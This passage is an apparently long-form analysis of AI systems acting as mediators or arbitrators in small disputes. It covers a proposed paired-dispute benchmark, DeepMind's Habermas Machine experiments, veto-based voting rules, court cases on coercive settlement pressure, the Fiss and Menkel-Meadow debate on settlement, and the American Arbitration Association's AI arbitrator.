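A better test would use pairs of disputes that are almost identical but call for different responses. The jersey dispute could be made into such a pair. In the first version, the buyer's copy of the listing is too blurred to read, so either side could win a ruling. Both would gain from the 70-to-61 deal, and a good neutral would ask whether they want to look for a settlement. In the second version, the copy is clear and shows that the seller promised a Kobe Bryant jersey. The buyer would now win outright and would do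 worse under the same deal, so the AI should rule, or at least tell both sides how it would rule before it mentions a settlement.

Other versions could change the request instead of the evidence. If both parties write that they have already tried to settle and want a decision, the AI should not ask even one more question about settling. If they ask only for help reaching an agreement, the AI should not issue a ruling.

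A model should earn a point only if it handles both halves of a pair correctly. A model that always steers people towards agreement, or one that always rules, would get half of the individual cases right but none of the pairs. Guessing would get about a quarter of the pairs right. With 200 pairs, the margin of error would be at most about 7 percentage points, small enough to distinguish a good model from a poor one.

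Legal experts and mediators would have to label the cases before seeing any model's answers. They would also write a sealed ruling for each case, or give the odds if the evidence is unclear. If they can't agree on whether to rule or mediate, the case should go into a separate group where asking the parties counts as correct.

The test should score the result as well as the choice of procedure. A settlement should lose points if either party gets less than it could expect from the sealed ruling, and a ruling should lose points if it contradicts the evidence.

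Simulated parties would be good enough for most of this, because the main thing to measure is the AI's own choice. To measure satisfaction, the researchers should run a smaller set with real people and pay them according to the points they win. Afterwards, they could open the sealed ruling and ask each person which outcome they would have preferred.

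## The Habermas Machine and what counts as common ground

Google DeepMind has tested an AI mediator, the Habermas Machine, on thousands of people, though with political questions instead of disputes. The system reads what each member of a small group thinks about a question and writes a statement that the whole group should be able to endorse. DeepMind named it after Jürgen Habermas, the philosopher its developers credit with the idea that rational people who deliberate under ideal conditions will reach agreement.

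Two flatmates who want to settle need something similar. Somebody has to draft the terms, and if there are several drafts, there has to be a rule for choosing one. The choice of drafts and rule can determine much of the outcome before anyone issues a ruling.

### From five opinions to one statement

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, describe the procedure. A group of about five people spends roughly 15 minutes on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16:

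1. Each person privately writes an opinion, on average 65 words long.
2. A language model drafts 16 group statements from the opinions.
3. Another model predicts, from each person's opinion, how that person would rank the drafts.
4. A voting rule called the Schulze method combines the predicted rankings and picks a winner. The software holds this simulated election four times, which leaves four drafts.
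5. The people rank the four drafts themselves, and the Schulze method picks the group's statement.
6. Each person privately writes a critique of that statement. The models produce new drafts that take the critiques into account, and the people rank those too.
7. Everyone says whether they prefer the original statement or the revised one.

The cycle of critique and revision could continue, but the experiments stopped after one round.

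The Schulze method compares the drafts two at a time. One draft beats another if more people rank it higher, and a draft that beats all the others wins. If the results form a circle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, the method compares chains of victories and rates each chain by its narrowest victory. Tessler and colleagues wanted a rule that keeps near-identical drafts from splitting the vote, and the Schulze method does this.

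Both models are versions of Chinchilla, an old DeepMind language model, trained further on ratings and rankings from earlier groups. The developers tested the system with different parts removed and found that the simulated election contributed most to people's approval. An AI drafting terms for two flatmates could likewise write many versions and predict how each person would react before showing them any.

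### The UK experiments of 2023

The published experiments involved 5,734 adults in the United Kingdom. To compare the machine with human mediators, Tessler and colleagues formed 75 groups of six and made one member of each group its mediator. The mediators received some training and earned a bonus whenever the group preferred their statement. The groups preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time.

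The machine's lead over amateurs was modest. Independent raters found its statements clearer and more informative, but no better at summarising the opinions fairly or including the minority's view. Its statements were also longer, averaging 126 words to the amateurs' 105, but people still endorsed them more strongly after an adjustment for length.

The critiques made a clearer difference. In three other sets of groups, people preferred the revised statement to the original 64% to 68% of the time. To test whether people just liked whatever came last, Tessler and colleagues ran a further experiment in which some of the later statements ignored the critiques. People ranked the statements that used the critiques higher.

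Opinions also moved closer together. Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the gap between the share of a group that agreed with a position and the share that disagreed, so a group split four to one scores 60 points. Agreement rose by about eight points on average, and in one set of groups the share that were unanimous rose from 23% to 39%. Groups whose members only read each other's opinions did not converge. Statements by human mediators seemed to have a similar effect when the group preferred them, so the procedure may matter more than the AI.

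Shifts in opinion somewhat favoured majorities. The larger side grew in 29% to 32% of discussions and the smaller side in 20% to 26%. The statements were fairer to minorities than these shifts suggest. Minorities made up 29% of their groups on average, and their opinions had a weight of 29% in the first statements and 36% in the revised ones, according to an analysis of the wording.

In April and May 2023, the team also ran a non-binding virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to represent the UK population. Support for trying to reduce the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, while views on Brexit did not change.

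### AI delegates

Michiel Bakker, one of the machine's developers, later worked on a platform where AI agents take part in people's place. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes how each agent interviews its user and keeps notes. The agent can then join discussions by itself, where it writes an opinion, may propose a joint statement and ranks the proposals. The Schulze method again determines the winner.

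Agents' opinions were more alike when written from general notes (average similarity 0.745) than when written after an interview about the topic (0.649). In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions opened with the same phrase. The comparison is rough because only 33 opinions came from topic interviews. Still, an agent that negotiates for a flatmate from general notes may argue for what a typical flatmate would want.

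Low and colleagues also had AI judges compare ten ways of producing a joint statement. No method was best at both reflecting the participants' views and giving a policymaker something to act on. A group discussing politics can accept a vague statement that everyone recognises as their own, but a settlement has to specify who pays how much and by when.

### When three people outvote two

In *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (March 2026), Chooi, Gölz and colleagues objected to the voting rule, the Schulze method, because it follows even narrow majorities. Suppose three members of a group rank five statements in the order a, b, c, d, e, and the other two rank them in reverse. Statement a beats every other statement by three votes to two and wins, although two of the five people like it least. The minority's 36% weight in the UK statements is an average over many groups, so it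 doesn't guarantee the minority any weight in a particular group.

Chooi and colleagues propose a standard that the economist Hervé Moulin introduced in 1981, the proportional veto core. It consists of the options left when every group of people may block a share of the options in proportion to its size. A group can block an option if all its members prefer the same set of other options to it, and

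share of the menu in that set > 1 − the group's share of the people

The two people in the minority are 40% of the group, so they can block a statement if they both prefer more than 60% of the menu to it. They block statement a because they both prefer the other four, or 80% of the menu. The three people in the majority can block a statement if they all prefer more than 40% of the menu to it, so they block d and e. Statements b and c survive, so the majority still gets something on its side of the middle, but not its favourite.

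To see how often this matters, Chooi and colleagues had GPT-5 mini play 100 people with different backgrounds. For each of six American political topics, it wrote one statement per person and ranked all 100 from each person's point of view. The voting rules then had to choose after seeing only 20 people and 20 statements. The score is the number of percentage points by which the blocking threshold would have to rise before nobody could block the chosen statement. A score of zero means that the statement is in the core. These are the averages for the three most polarising topics:

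| How the statement was chosen | Abortion | Electoral College | Healthcare |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rule based on vetoes | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Borda count (points for each place in a ranking) | 0.75 | 0.23 | 0.05 |
| Schulze method | 1.08 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Most first places | 8.65 | 4.60 | 1.58 |
| At random | 6.09 | 1.08 | 0.82 |

The veto rule was bound to do well because it is designed to meet this standard. The Schulze method scored at least ten times worse on all three topics, but it still missed the core by only about one point on abortion and less on the others. This suggests that the Schulze method rarely overrides a minority badly, at least among simulated people, though the objection still holds for anyone who wants a guarantee.

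Language models that write the compromise themselves produced a more worrying result. When the simulated population was mixed, a model that had read 20 statements about abortion wrote a compromise that missed the core by about half a point. When everyone was conservative, it missed by 23 points, worse than a statement picked at random (17.5). Giving the model descriptions of the people reduced the miss to 11 points, while the veto rule missed by 0.1. Chooi and colleagues had expected the model to do worse with such a group because developers train models to suit the general public. If two people share an unusual idea of fairness, perhaps from their trade or religion, an AI could write a compromise that looks balanced to outsiders but suits neither of them.

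### Two parties with equal vetoes

With only two people, neither can be outvoted by a majority. If one flatmate ranks five proposals a, b, c, d, e and the other ranks them in reverse, every pairwise comparison is tied at one vote each. The Schulze method then produces a five-way tie that includes both extremes, a and e, so a separate rule has to break it.

The proportional veto core gives a definite answer. Each party is half of the group, so either of them alone can block a proposal by preferring more than half of the menu to it. Together they are the whole group, and the threshold falls to zero, so they block a proposal if they both prefer even one other. A proposal therefore survives if it passes two tests:

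- No other proposal is better for both parties.
- Neither party prefers more than half of the proposals to it.

All five proposals pass the first test, because switching from any one to another helps one flatmate and hurts the other. Proposal b fails the second test because one flatmate prefers three of the five, c, d and e, to it. Proposal d fails because the other flatmate prefers a, b and c. Proposals a and e also fail, because in each case one flatmate prefers all four alternatives. Only c passes both tests, since each flatmate prefers just two proposals to it.

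The flatmates could find it without software by taking turns striking out the proposal they like least. One strikes e, the other strikes a, then they strike d and b in turn, which leaves c.

The same test can find a trade. The jersey dispute had twelve packages with mutual apologies. If we rank them for each side using the average weights from earlier, the buyer blocks its five worst, the seller blocks a different five, and two survive. One is the 70-to-61 deal, and the other is a partial refund with both reviews taken down. These are two of the three packages that both sides prefer to a coin toss. Unlike the Nash solution, the method needs only each side's ranking, which is easier to ask for than points.

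But the core doesn't depend on what happens if the parties don't agree. If the buyer had an 80% chance of winning everything, both surviving deals would be worth less to the buyer than a ruling, and the core would still contain exactly those two. Equal vetoes are fair to people with equal claims, such as members of a citizens' assembly discussing the voting age, but a buyer with a clear copy of the listing has a better claim than the seller. An AI could use the core to find a promising proposal, but both parties must be free to turn it down and take the ruling.

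### Whoever writes the menu

If nobody had written down b, c or d, the result would change even though the flatmates want the same things. With only a and e on the menu, each flatmate prefers one of the two proposals to the other. That is exactly half the menu, not more than half, so both extremes survive and no compromise appears.

A neutral third party can also shift the compromise by choosing which options to offer. Suppose one flatmate holds a $100 deposit that the other wants back, and each can veto two of the five repayments the AI lists. If the list is $0, $25, $50, $75 and $100, only $50 survives. If it is $0, $70, $80, $90 and $100, only $80 does. Both lists include the extremes, and both people have the same veto either way, so the $30 difference would be hard for them to notice.

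Chooi and colleagues accept that the set of candidate statements matters and make it part of the definition. They give every possible statement a weight, such as the probability that a particular language model would write it, and a group can veto a share of the total weight. In their example, a model writes neutral summaries 99% of the time and insults a minority the other 1%. Even a small minority can block the insult, because nearly all the other statements are better. The Schulze method ignores how many similar drafts there are, so a slight majority could make the insult win.

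The veto core protects a group from a majority but, unlike the Schulze method, not from duplicate proposals. Three versions of a proposal to repay about $80 pull the result towards $80, as happened with the second menu.

Weighting also helps show whether 16 drafts are enough. Chooi and colleagues prove that statements within ten points of the core always make up at least a tenth of the menu by weight. If the drafts are independent, 16 of them will include such a statement at least 81% of the time. Identifying a good draft is harder, because in the worst case the number of drafts needed grows with the inverse square of the permitted error, so halving the error takes about four times as many.

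This work is close to generative social choice, a framework by Fish and colleagues in which a language model supplies options that no voter has proposed. The framework aims to produce several statements that together represent a population, so a minority can have a statement of its own. That works for opinions, but two flatmates in a dispute over money would each get their own statement when they need to settle on a single amount.

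Letting the parties write the menu doesn't solve the problem either. If one flatmate proposes $0 and $5 and the other proposes $95 and $100, then $5 and $95 remain after the striking out. Spacing the options evenly between the two demands brings back splitting the difference, which rewards exaggeration. A more defensible menu covers the rulings that the evidence could support. If an AI thinks the correct repayment is between $60 and $100, it can list evenly spaced figures from that range, explain why it chose the range, and let either flatmate add to the list before they start striking options out.

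### Whether agreement is the right aim

Other critics object to the goal more than to the voting rule. Volpe (2025), in *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, accepts that AI can benefit deliberation but warns that an AI that generates consensus raises problems about what kind of agreement it produces and whom that agreement includes. Zaghouani (2026), in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, interprets Volpe's concern as partly about autonomy, which suffers when people can't contest how a system represents them.

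Palomo Hernández, in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, argues that the machine is based on a misreading of the philosopher it is named after. Habermas wanted people to be open to agreement when they argue, but he accepted that they might not reach it. Deliberation is also supposed to let people examine their preferences by giving each other reasons, but the machine's users never speak to one another. They only write opinions and rate drafts. Palomo Hernández adds that users have no way to finish without an agreement or to discover that two positions are irreconcilable.

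That last criticism is right about the software, which always returns a winner, even if everyone dislikes all the drafts. It is less fair to the experiments, because people rated how strongly they agreed with each statement, so a failure would have shown up in the ratings. In 60% of discussions, participants also reported that their view had not changed. To avoid mistaking the top-ranked draft for an agreement, an AI mediator can ask each party whether they accept it and report an impasse if either says no.

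The developers have a broader answer, though they did not write it as a reply to these critics. In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) use "common ground" to mean whatever people accept for the purposes of a conversation, whether or not they believe it deeply. A statement can therefore take the form "The group agrees on X, but disagrees on Y" and serve as the agenda for a vote or a negotiation. The developers also describe the machine's outputs as proposals that people can criticise or reject, and point out that a different voting rule could better protect minorities.

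This is a good answer if the system actually writes such statements. But it was trained to write statements that people endorse, and people may endorse a pleasant generality more readily than a blunt account of their differences. The developers worry that the method could produce short, bland statements in very large groups. Zaghouani would require each draft to include a "tension" line listing the conflicts it leaves unresolved, and would let participants challenge any clause that misrepresents them and veto the result. Nobody has yet tested this on real groups, but the tension line would be easy to add to a prompt.

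### From opinions to disputes

The critique round should work as well for a settlement as for a political statement. An AI can easily ask both flatmates what is wrong with a draft and then revise it. The UK groups preferred the revised version about two times in three.

Critiques are also easy to abuse when money is at stake. The UK participants had little reason to misstate their opinions, and Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that the system assumes they were sincere. When people objected to a draft, the revision moved towards the minority, which corrected the draft's lean towards the majority. A flatmate who noticed that objections shift the draft would have an incentive to object to everything. The AI should ask for a reason with each objection and change the draft only if the reason is sound.

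Convergence, the most striking result in the UK, may be undesirable in a dispute. Nobody is cheated when five people move closer together on the minimum wage, but if an AI persuades a flatmate who is owed the whole deposit that half is fair, the flatmate loses $50. The Habermas Machine cannot prevent this because it does not check facts. Tessler and colleagues warn that ill-informed opinions can lead to an ill-informed statement. In the jersey dispute, a false account of the listing would enter the draft the same way.

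The parties' relationship also matters more. People in the UK groups had no need to get along afterwards, so having every exchange go through the machine did them little harm, but flatmates have to keep living together. In the Maryland courts, more time in private meetings was associated with worse results, and the developers concede that resolving a conflict may depend on trust and empathy, which private exchanges with a machine do little to build.

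*The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (Sharoff, 2026) describes a survey of 1,850 people in Germany, which found that they were less willing to join a deliberation if AI facilitated it, especially if they were already sceptical of AI. Two people who bring a quarrel to a chatbot have presumably overcome that reluctance, but they asked it for a decision and may not want to spend an hour criticising drafts.

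For the flatmates, the most useful part of the method may be a statement that "agrees on X, but disagrees on Y". The AI could draft a short list of points, let each flatmate approve or reject every line, and move any line that either rejects to a disputed list. Suppose both accept that the carpet was clean in September, that it had a wine stain by June and that cleaning it cost $60, but each blames the other's guest. The AI then only has to rule on whose guest stained the carpet, and neither flatmate has had to give up any money to reach that point.

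## Judges and arbitrators who pressed for settlement

Judges and arbitrators often want the parties to settle, and they can decide the case if the parties don't. Two court cases, one about a fine and the other about a dinner, show how hard a judge or arbitrator can push for settlement.

### A fine for settling late

Patricia Kothe sued Dr James Smith and three other defendants for malpractice, asking for $2 million. Three weeks before the trial, the judge met the lawyers and apparently recommended that they settle for $20,000 to $30,000, according to *Kothe v. Smith* (1985), a ruling by the Second Circuit, a US federal appeals court. He warned them that if they settled for a similar sum once the trial had begun, he would penalise whoever had caused the delay.

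Kothe's lawyer told the judge in confidence that she would take $20,000, but Smith never received a demand below $50,000. His insurer, which ran his defence, offered $5,000 the day before the trial, and Kothe refused. After one day in court they settled for $20,000. The judge then ordered Smith alone to pay $2,480, most of it to Kothe's lawyer and her medical witness.

The Second Circuit cancelled the penalty. The law favours voluntary settlement, but judges may not coerce parties into settling, and the federal rule on pretrial conferences was not meant for "clubbing the parties" into a compromise. The judges found it especially troubling that only Smith had to pay. Kothe had never asked him for less than $50,000, so Smith would have had to raise his own offer without a lower demand from Kothe. Smith's lawyer was also entitled to reconsider after hearing Kothe testify, because nobody can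 be sure before trial how a witness will come across.

The appeal judges praised the trial judge for encouraging talks and did not criticise him for recommending a figure, but they condemned the penalty he attached to ignoring it.

The threat also undermined its own aim of encouraging settlement. It applied only to parties who settled during the trial, so Smith would have avoided the penalty by continuing to a verdict. Instead, a $20,000 settlement cost him $22,480. The judge had made settling more expensive just when the parties were learning something that helped them agree.

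An AI can't fine anyone, but a company that uses one can penalize users who refuse to settle. A marketplace might charge $5 for a ruling only if the user has turned down the AI's proposed deal, or move that user to the back of the queue. The AI could also repeat the trial judge's other mistake. If both flatmates have told it their limits in confidence, it may know that a deal is possible and treat the one who holds out as unreasonable, even though that flatmate doesn't know what the other would accept.

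Some judges have gone further and treated refusing to settle as misconduct. In *Keller v. Mobil Corporation*, a trial court dismissed an employee's case partly because her "persistent refusal to settle" had caused the company hardship, and she appealed. In *Dawson v. United States* (1995), the Fifth Circuit reviewed sanctions against two government lawyers under a local rule that required a good-faith effort to settle. Such a rule lets the neutral decide whether a party had a good enough reason to say no, though it sounds harmless and a developer could easily put it in a prompt.

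### A figure over dinner

In the Hong Kong case, a husband and wife held shares in a company that owned 70% of a coal mining venture in mainland China, as Arbitration Law Monthly's *Failed mediation* explains. They transferred the shares, then asked three arbitrators in Xi'an to undo the transfer in a case against Keeneye Holdings. The arbitrators suggested mediation, which the local rules allowed, according to Lloyd's Law Reporter's *Gao Haiyan v Keeneye Holdings Ltd*.

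After the first hearing, one of the arbitrators and an official of the arbitration commission had dinner with a friend of Keeneye's at a Shangri-La hotel and proposed that Keeneye pay the couple RMB 250 million, then about $37 million. Clifford Chance's *Shenanigans in Shangri-La* (2011) reports that they also asked the friend to "work on" Keeneye to accept. Keeneye didn't pay, and the arbitrators ruled for the couple.

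A court in Xi'an rejected Keeneye's challenge to the award, and the couple then asked the Hong Kong courts to enforce it. In April 2011 the first judge refused. HSF Kramer's *Hong Kong courts consider the mediation arbitration procedure* (2011) explains that the judge concluded the events would make a fair-minded observer fear a real risk of bias. He did not have to find that the arbitrators were actually biased.

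That observer would have reason to worry. The arbitrators may have thought all along that the couple were right, or they may have turned against Keeneye because it rejected their figure. The award would be the same either way, so an outsider can't tell which happened.

The Court of Appeal reversed the decision on December 2, 2011, a date given in Mondaq's *Med-Arb and bias* (2011). It had several reasons:

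- Keeneye knew about the dinner, took part in another hearing and complained only after it had lost. By staying silent it had waived the objection.
- The Xi'an court had already considered the complaint, and its view deserved weight.
- Whether the dinner suggested bias depended partly on how people normally conduct mediation in Xi'an. The appeal judges could understand the first judge's unease, since mediators in Hong Kong work differently.
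- A Hong Kong court should refuse to enforce an award only if enforcement would violate the "most basic notions of morality and justice", a standard that Hogan Lovells (2011) quote.

The appeal judges therefore didn't endorse the dinner as good practice. D'Agostino (2012), in *Arb-med procedures and enforcement in Hong Kong*, reads the decision as part of a long line of decisions in which Hong Kong courts keep their role in enforcement as mechanical as possible. The first judge's question is more useful to someone designing an AI neutral, who wants to know how to keep the parties' trust, because a court can uphold an award even if the parties don't trust it.

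The two cases treat the same kinds of conduct quite differently:

| Conduct | *Kothe* | *Gao*, first judge | *Gao*, appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalising a party over settlement | Coercion | Did not arise | Did not arise |
| Naming a figure | Not criticised | Objectionable in the way the arbitrators promoted it | Tolerable |
| Dealing privately with one side | Made the penalty less fair | Suggested bias | Did not justify refusing enforcement |
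| Failing to object in time | Did not arise | Excused | Waived the complaint |

Proposing a settlement figure seems acceptable if both sides hear it openly and lose nothing by refusing. In Xi'an, the figure reached Keeneye through a friend who had been told to persuade the company. An AI would do much the same if it told one flatmate in a private chat that $60 was fair and asked them to persuade the other.

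The rule about failing to object is harder to apply to an AI. It makes sense for companies with lawyers, since otherwise a party could keep quiet, wait for the result and complain only if it lost. But objecting to a neutral's conduct means criticising the person who is about to decide your case, and most marketplace users don't know they can object. An AI shouldn't take silence as consent to being steered toward settlement. It could offer a "just give us the ruling" button and tell both parties that using it won't affect the result.

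### Fiss's argument against settlement

Both cases turned on pressure from a particular neutral. Owen Fiss, a law professor at Yale, thought that settlement was often a poor substitute for judgment even when nobody had pushed too hard. Fiss (1984), in *Against Settlement*, compared it to plea bargaining, in which a criminal defendant pleads guilty in return for a lighter charge or sentence. His argument goes like this:

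1. Unequal resources distort the bargain. A poorer party may be less able to predict the result of a trial, may need money at once and may be unable to pay for a trial at all.
2. The people who agree to a settlement may have no authority to speak for everyone it affects.
3. Many cases come back to court later. After a settlement the judge has no findings on which to base any further orders.
4. Courts exist to interpret the law and enforce public values, as well as to keep the peace. When the parties settle, the public gets no statement of what the law requires.
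5. Courts should therefore not promote settlement as generally better than judgment.

Fiss objected to a movement that treated settlement as good in itself, and to new court rules that encouraged it, though he did not want to force anyone to go to trial. He thought the movement's supporters pictured two neighbours who had quarrelled and asked a stranger for help, which he considered badly misleading about courts. That picture fits two flatmates and a chatbot rather well, so each part of his argument should be tested again before it is applied to them.

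#### Unequal resources

A claimant who is certain to win $1,000 in court but would have to spend $300 to get it gains nothing by refusing a $700 offer. As Fiss points out, a claimant who accepts pays for a trial that never takes place. A nearly free ruling removes the $300 discount, so in this respect an AI improves on the courts Fiss had in mind.

If the AI delays its ruling, a party who needs the money soon may again settle at a discount. A flatmate who needs a $100 deposit back for Friday's rent may accept $60 on Thursday. Fiss described injured people doing the same on a larger scale, accepting less than their claims were worth because they couldn't wait.

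Differences in skill also remain. One flatmate may write fluently, know some law and have prepared with a better chatbot, while the other answers in half-sentences. Fiss argued that a judge can at least try to offset such inequality by asking questions and calling witnesses, though he expected this to help only a little. An AI can do some of this by reading the lease and asking the quieter flatmate to respond to each point, but it can't do much for someone who gives in during a negotiation.

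#### Authority to agree

The malpractice case illustrates Fiss's second point. Smith was the defendant, but his insurer controlled the defence, and the trial judge, "determined to get the attention of the carrier", fined Smith. Fiss worried even more about large groups. A union president might settle to stay in power, and someone who sues on behalf of thousands of customers is usually self-appointed.

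Two flatmates mostly speak for themselves, but settling their dispute is harder when a third person shares the flat or when one of them uses an AI agent that accepts terms on its own. A court's judgment can bind people who weren't in the room because its authority comes from the law. An AI's ruling gets its authority only from the people who asked for it, so it can't legitimately bind the third flatmate any more than a settlement could. Before ruling or helping the two settle, the AI should ask who else would have to live with the result.

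#### Later supervision

In 1920 the US government settled a case against the big meat packers, and the agreed order governed the industry for almost half a century. When the companies asked for changes in 1960, the judge had to work out what danger the order had been meant to address. Fiss thought this bordered on the absurd. The same problem arises more often when divorced parents return to court over custody.

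Flatmates who agree on a cleaning rota may well come back to the AI in a month too. If it helped them reach terms without establishing who had been doing the cleaning, it has no baseline for judging a complaint that the rota is unfair. A written record of the agreed facts would help. Fiss objected to that as well, because agreed "findings" are a product of bargaining. The AI can reduce this problem by marking which facts it checked against messages or photographs and which the flatmates accepted in order to settle.

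#### A public statement of the law

Fiss's last point is weakest in a private chat, where a ruling about one deposit creates no precedent and nobody else will read it. It matters much more in a marketplace, where a seller who sends the wrong jersey to fifty buyers can settle with each of them separately, leaving the fifty-first with no warning. The company that runs the marketplace can see the pattern and could act on it even if every dispute settles.

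The marketplace might also publish its AI's rulings so that buyers and sellers know what to expect. That would restore some of what Fiss thought settlement destroys, but not what he valued most, which was judges stating the public's values. Judges are entitled to do that because they are officials whom the public had a part in choosing. The public had no part in choosing a marketplace's AI, so its published rulings should explain the company's terms and not claim to settle what is just.

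Supporters of settlement could reply that people keep their agreements better than they obey judgments. Fiss, citing the small-claims study from Maine, answered that defendants may comply more because settlements require less of them. He was partly right, since mediated debts in the study were smaller, but their size did not explain the whole difference.

### Whose dispute it is

Fiss had called settlement "a truce more than a true reconciliation". Two law professors, Andrew McThenia and Thomas Shaffer, replied to him within about a year. They argued from a religious point of view that the aim should be reconciliation, and that a process that brings people back together can also do justice. They thought the relationship itself was worth repairing, and that a judgment could not repair it.

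This reply is strong for flatmates, who have to share a kitchen the next morning, but much weaker for a buyer and a seller who will never deal with each other again. Reconciliation also requires both people to be willing. Someone who has asked for a ruling may want nothing more to do with the other side, and an AI should not insist that they make up.

Some of the disagreement is about what the word "settlement" brings to mind. Moffitt jokes in *Three Things To Be Against* (2010) that some readers would find opposing settlement as obvious as opposing corruption, while settlement's enthusiasts would see that opposition as an attack on autonomy.

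Menkel-Meadow, a law professor who has also worked as a mediator and arbitrator, gives the fullest defence of settlement in *Whose Dispute Is It Anyway* (1995), though she limits it to some cases. She asks who owns a dispute once it enters the legal system. If the public owns it, as Fiss and his allies tend to think, the parties can't simply take it away from the judge. If the system is a service that people choose to use, the parties still own the dispute and can end it on any terms they both accept.

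The second view suits an AI much better, since two flatmates have no duty to set a precedent for others. But it supports a ruling just as strongly as a settlement. If the dispute belongs to the flatmates and they have asked for a decision, an AI that keeps steering them towards agreement is also taking control of the dispute away from them.

Menkel-Meadow also argues that settling doesn't have to mean giving something up. Her example is two people who divide a piece of chocolate cake into cake and icing instead of halves. She thinks courts are more likely to cause bad compromises, because they reduce most harms to money and then name a winner. Parties who settle can exchange apologies or agree on how to behave in future. If they depart from the law, they may be following a principle that matters more to them, such as a religious one.

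She answers the worry about power by noting that money and experience also help people win trials. The law remains a fallback, because either party can refuse a settlement and go back to court. She admits in a footnote that this assumes the parties know what a court would do and can afford to find out, which she calls "very big assumptions". An AI can make these assumptions true by telling both flatmates, for free, how it would rule.

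Her defence depends on real consent, and she lists situations in which it is missing:

- A court has forced the parties into the process.
- The lawyers have made the decision for their clients.
- A party cannot afford to wait for a trial.
- The two sides are so unequal that agreement means little.

The flatmate who takes $60 because the rent is due on Friday belongs on this list.

Fiss doubted that anyone could sort cases in advance into those to settle and those to judge, because the trouble with settlement comes from things like the parties' wealth, which the type of case doesn't reveal. Menkel-Meadow came close to agreeing. She had once tried to describe which cases suit which process, but gave up the idea of assigning them beforehand. After two months of mediating car accident cases in Los Angeles, she moved even closer to Fiss's view, because small claims about money kept raising questions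 about race, fraud and responsible driving.

A developer who gives an AI a fixed list of disputes to mediate shouldn't rely on the list alone, because two deposit disputes can look identical in the first message even though the tenant in one of them may be afraid of the other party. The AI has to keep watching for warning signs after the talks begin and be ready to end the talks.

### When looking for a middle is unfair

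#### Abuse and threats

A person who is afraid of the other party may agree to anything. Under the Model Standards of Conduct for Mediators, which three American professional bodies adopted in 2005, a mediator who learns of domestic abuse between the parties must take appropriate steps, which can include ending the mediation. The Istanbul Convention, a European treaty on violence against women, requires its member countries to prohibit compulsory mediation in the cases it covers.

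An AI in a shared chat can't easily apply such rules. Human mediators can ask each person privately beforehand whether they feel safe. If an AI asks the same question in front of both, the person in danger can't answer honestly, and the question may provoke the other person. The AI would need a private way to ask, and to know that the abuser isn't holding the phone.

A ruling isn't necessarily safer than a settlement, because telling a violent flatmate to hand over $100 could put the other one at risk that evening. When an AI sees signs of abuse, it should stop proposing terms, avoid announcing a winner and, if it can do so privately, point the frightened person to people who can help. It can tell both of them that it can't decide the matter, without saying why.

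A less violent threat can still ruin consent. If one flatmate in a deposit dispute writes "pay me half or I'll tell your boss about the party", the other would be paying for silence, whatever the merits of the deposit claim. The AI shouldn't treat that demand as an opening offer.

#### A baseless claim

A compromise suggests that each side has a point. Menkel-Meadow cites the philosopher Martin Golding for the stronger claim that each party to a compromise must see some moral legitimacy in the other's case. She uses his work to defend compromise, but it also shows when compromise is inappropriate. If a flatmate has invented damage to keep a deposit, proposing a split treats the lie as if it had some legitimacy.

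Baseless claims are normally worth something because they are expensive to fight. If defending yourself costs $15, it makes sense to pay up to $15 to settle. Menkel-Meadow saw people in Los Angeles settle out of frustration, to get rid of a nuisance. A free and accurate ruling would reduce the value of such a claim to zero, but an AI that prefers compromise would raise it again. A buyer who makes ten false refund claims and accepts a $20 compromise on each earns $200 and has a reason to make more.

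Mediation rules offer only partial protection here. The European Code of Conduct for Mediators lets a mediator end the process if the settlement looks illegal or unenforceable, but paying someone to drop a foolish claim is usually legal and enforceable. So the AI has to protect the honest party by saying early that it sees no basis for the claim.

#### Harm to people who are absent

Two people can both be satisfied with an agreement that harms someone else. The flatmates might decide to hide a burn in the carpet from the landlord, or to leave the whole cleaning bill to the third tenant. A seller might agree to refund the buyer of a heater that caught fire if the buyer deletes the review.

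Courts must review some settlements that affect people who did not negotiate them. In a class action, where one person sues on behalf of a large group, a US federal court must approve the settlement. When the government settles an antitrust case, a judge must decide whether the terms serve the public interest. Fiss found both checks weak because once the two sides have agreed and want the judge's approval, nobody is left to argue against the settlement. Menkel-Meadow concedes that settlements can shift burdens onto outsiders and says she has not dealt with the problem.

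An AI would likewise face two users who agree with each other. It can refuse to draft the clause that requires silence about the heater and still help with the refund.

Publicity isn't always the remedy either. Menkel-Meadow points out that people who complain of sexual harassment often want privacy even if they win. The heater case is different because the next buyer could get hurt.

#### A question of fact

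Some people want to know what happened. If one flatmate asks whether the other went into their room, the answer is either yes or no, and a $30 payment leaves the question unanswered.

Money that depends on a disputed fact is a harder case. John Coons, whose work Menkel-Meadow admires, argued that courts should be free to divide an award when they can't resolve a doubt about the facts. Take the $75 jersey, and suppose the AI thinks it 70% likely that the listing promised what the buyer says. It could award the buyer the full $75 or 70% of it, which is $52.50:

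| Award to the buyer | Error if the buyer is right (70%) | Error if the seller is right (30%) | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| $75 | $0 | $75 | $22.50 |
| $52.50 | $22.50 | $52.50 | $31.50 |

The divided award is always wrong, and its average error is larger, but it avoids the largest mistake. Coons's idea looks most attractive at exactly 50%, where the two methods have the same average error. Two people who dislike risk might reasonably choose a divided award, provided the AI explains the choice and they both agree to it.

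That argument holds only when there is real doubt. If the seller's original listing is still online, the AI should read it before anyone talks about dividing the money.

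## The American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator

In November 2025, the American Arbitration Association, which runs arbitrations and mediations for a fee, launched an AI arbitrator. Its main job is to read the documents and work out who is right. It drafts a ruling for a human arbitrator to check and sign, whereas Mediator.ai and Adri help people agree.

At launch, the AI arbitrator accepted only two-party construction disputes that an arbitrator could decide from documents, without live witnesses. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) reports that the association trained it on more than 1,500 construction awards. It now also accepts two-party commercial disputes that can be decided from documents, according to the American Arbitration Association's product page, *AI Arbitrator*.

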